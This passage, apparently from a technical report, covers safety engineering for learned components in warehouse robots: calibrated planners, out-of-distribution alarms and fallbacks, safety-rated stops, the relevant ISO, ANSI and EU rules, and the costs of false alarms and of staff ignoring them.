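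Later methods adjust the robot's caution more gradually. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) criticise SODA-MPC and similar methods for using the same error limit everywhere, even though a model may be more accurate in some situations than in others. Their planner learns how the error varies with the robot's state and action, giving more weight to calibration data from similar situations. It then stays farther from obstacles where the model is less reliable. They tested it in simulation on a car and a quadcopter.

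The guarantee weakens as the plan gets longer because the allowed chances of error add up. If each of 20 steps may exceed its error limit 1% of the time, the guarantee is only that all 20 will stay within their limits at least 80% of the time. The guarantee also requires that the same state and action always have the same result, which would not be true if there were a hidden puddle on the floor.

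*CoCoNav* (2026) also addresses navigation among pedestrians. It updates the error limits as people move, proposes several paths, and checks both the intended path and a contingency plan before the robot continues. Its tests included a real four-legged robot.

### Carrying the guarantee over to a warehouse aisle

SODA-MPC's calibration limits only false alarms. Avoiding collisions depends on the alarm sounding in time and on the fallback's assumptions holding, and several of those assumptions are doubtful in a warehouse.

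The robot needs an accurate model of how it will respond to commands. Contreras and colleagues assume it has one, but a wet floor can double the stopping distance. The robot also needs data on where every person is and how fast each could move. If shelves block its view, the calculation has to include people who might step out from behind them.

The robot also needs enough space to stop. At 2 m/s, a transporter that brakes at 0.5 m/s² takes 4 seconds and 4 metres to stop. A person running towards it at 4.5 m/s would cover 18 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start braking when the person was 22 metres away. Braking at the wet floor's limit of 2.9 m/s² would reduce this distance to about 3.8 metres, but a 0.4-second delay in the alarm would add 2.6 metres. In a busy aisle, the fallback might keep the robot stationary much of the time. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that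 it may be too cautious in crowded places.

Finally, the monitor can detect unusual behaviour only if it appears in the models' inputs. The running pedestrian's positions did, but many dynamics shifts do not. The fallback must also not depend on whatever caused the alarm. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says the safety benefit of such a fallback depends on which problems the monitor detects, how quickly control switches, what the fallback can do, and whether the monitor and fallback can fail together. For example, a dirty camera lens could disable both the alarm and a fallback that uses the same camera.

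### Safety-rated functions and the learned detector

A safety-rated function is a protective action, such as stopping for a person, that engineers design to a specified level of reliability. A common design uses a laser scanner and separate control hardware to stop the robot when anything enters a fixed zone. The function works whether or not the learned models detect a problem.

Site trials of a detector cannot come close to establishing the required reliability. At performance level d, a common requirement for protective stops, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. Showing this through testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 250 days for 500 robots working around the clock. Engineers instead rely on duplicate hardware, automatic self-tests and known failure rates of components. These methods don't show how a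 neural network will respond to unfamiliar input.

The learned detector should be able to request a lower speed or a stop, but never cancel a safety-rated stop or shrink the zone that triggers it. It can still make the safety-rated function more effective. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, ANSI's summary of the standard for driverless trucks, the brakes must stop a truck within the range of its personnel detection under conditions the manufacturer specifies, including friction, slope and load.

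A wet floor can violate those conditions. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s and the scanner triggers full braking when a person is 0.5 metres away. On a dry floor the robot stops in 0.34 metres, but on a wet floor it hits the person at about 1 m/s, even though the scanner and brakes work as designed. A detector that recognised the wet floor earlier could have slowed the robot enough for it to stop in time.

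### What the standards and the law require

ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. Under the standard, a truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and must hold its load in place during an emergency stop. The final draft, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has sections on detecting people and on safety-related controls, but none specifically on machine learning. A learned component that performed one of these functions would have to meet the same requirements as any other. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of some settings, including freezers.

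ISO published a revised standard for industrial arms, ISO 10218, in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the revision replaces a blanket reliability requirement with a default level for each safety function. The default is level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop or for reduced speed, which may not exceed 0.25 m/s. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. The standard also requires a normal stop that doesn't accidentally release the load. These requirements apply whether the function's software is learned or hand-written.

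R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots. According to SupplyChainBrain, its three parts are for manufacturers, integrators and users. The first part appeared in 2020 and the second in 2023. Part 2 requires organisations that deploy robots to assess the risks of each site before installation, including floor conditions and narrow passages, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. This requirement applies whether or not the robots use learned components. The list of changes drawn up for the alarm would be a useful starting point for the assessment.

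The EU Machinery Regulation singles out machine learning. It replaces the current directive from 20 January 2027, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). The EU listed the new ISO 10218 under the current directive in September 2026, so manufacturers should check that the listing carries over to the regulation.

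According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires an outside conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and for machinery with such systems built in. An alarm that only protects goods would probably fall outside these categories, but one that a site relies on to protect people could be covered.

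It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it is installed. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. Intertek, a certification company, would benefit from this broad reading. On a narrower reading, a fixed model does not evolve, so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body before relying on a fixed model.

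Warehouse operators may also take on a manufacturer's duties. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine must carry out a new conformity assessment. An operator that adds a learned stopping function, or keeps retraining one, needs to know whether each change counts as substantial.

### Should learned components protect people?

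EHS Today argues that robots should not rely on learned systems for safety, because these systems can behave unpredictably in unusual situations and nobody may be able to explain their decisions afterwards. The article recommends a separate safety layer with defined, verifiable rules that still works when the navigation software is wrong.

NVIDIA, which sells a safety platform for robots, argues by contrast that safety needs AI, because traditional methods suit structured environments and no longer work once robots work outside cages. Fixed sensors do have blind spots. The worker who died under a vehicle's raised forks in 2015 was probably outside the area covered by the vehicle's safety sensor, and a learned camera system might have recognised a person there.

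An example in EHS Today also shows a limit of fixed rules. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The article attributes the accident to a safety system that did not account for what the robot was carrying.

The two positions are compatible if learned components only add protection. For example, a camera system could trigger extra stops while the scanner can still stop the robot whenever it would have before. The positions are harder to reconcile if a learned system replaces the scanner, or if robots may drive faster when it classifies the aisle as empty. If the learned system missed a person, the robot could cause an injury that the older system would have prevented. Low disagreement among models is not enough evidence to justify either change, since models can agree and still be wrong.

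### Minutes of attention and harm avoided

The daily cost of staff attention is the number of alarms times the minutes each one takes, times the cost of a minute. The table applies this to the fleet of 500 robots, which runs 150,000 missions a day, 150 of them in unfamiliar conditions. In this example, as in an earlier one, scores are normally distributed and unfamiliar conditions raise them by three standard deviations. Each alarm takes ten minutes, staff time costs $40 an hour, and each correct alarm avoids an average of $50 in damage. These last three figures are invented.

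| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Staff time | Staff cost | Damage avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 112 | 269 hours | $10,750 | $5,600 | −$5,150 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 70 | 37 hours | $1,470 | $3,500 | $2,030 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 35 | 8 hours | $330 | $1,750 | $1,420 |

The middle threshold is best here. The loosest threshold catches more problems, but checking its alarms costs almost twice as much as the damage they prevent.

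A site can also use two thresholds, so that the robot slows down at the looser one and calls a person only at the stricter one. Slowing down for 20 metres delays the robot by about 4 seconds, so even 1,612 such responses would take less than two hours of robot time a day. This calculation is suitable for weighing damaged goods and lost time, but it should not be used to set how much protection people receive, which the safety-rated functions must provide.

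### Why staff stop responding

The table assumes that staff check every alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 7% of alarms are correct, so a worker would typically check about 14 to find one real problem. In laboratory experiments, many people have responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. If warehouse staff did the same, they would check 7% of the alarms and find about 8 of the 112 detected problems. They would find about 22 problems at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and about 25 at 0.01%, so they would find the most with the strictest threshold, even though it detects the fewest.

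Repeated false stops may also lead staff to work around an alarm, for example by muting it if that takes only one button. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Why Safety is a Blind Spot in Warehouse Innovation* describes how workers often rely on instinct and experience to get goods moving again when equipment stops. The worker who died in 2015 was probably trying to clear one of the many false stops caused by loose plastic wrap.

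The site should record how often staff check, dismiss and mute alarms. If staff dismiss most alarms within seconds, the detection rate from the staged trials no longer describes the protection the site gets. A muted detector should switch back on automatically after a set time, and the robot should drive more slowly until then.
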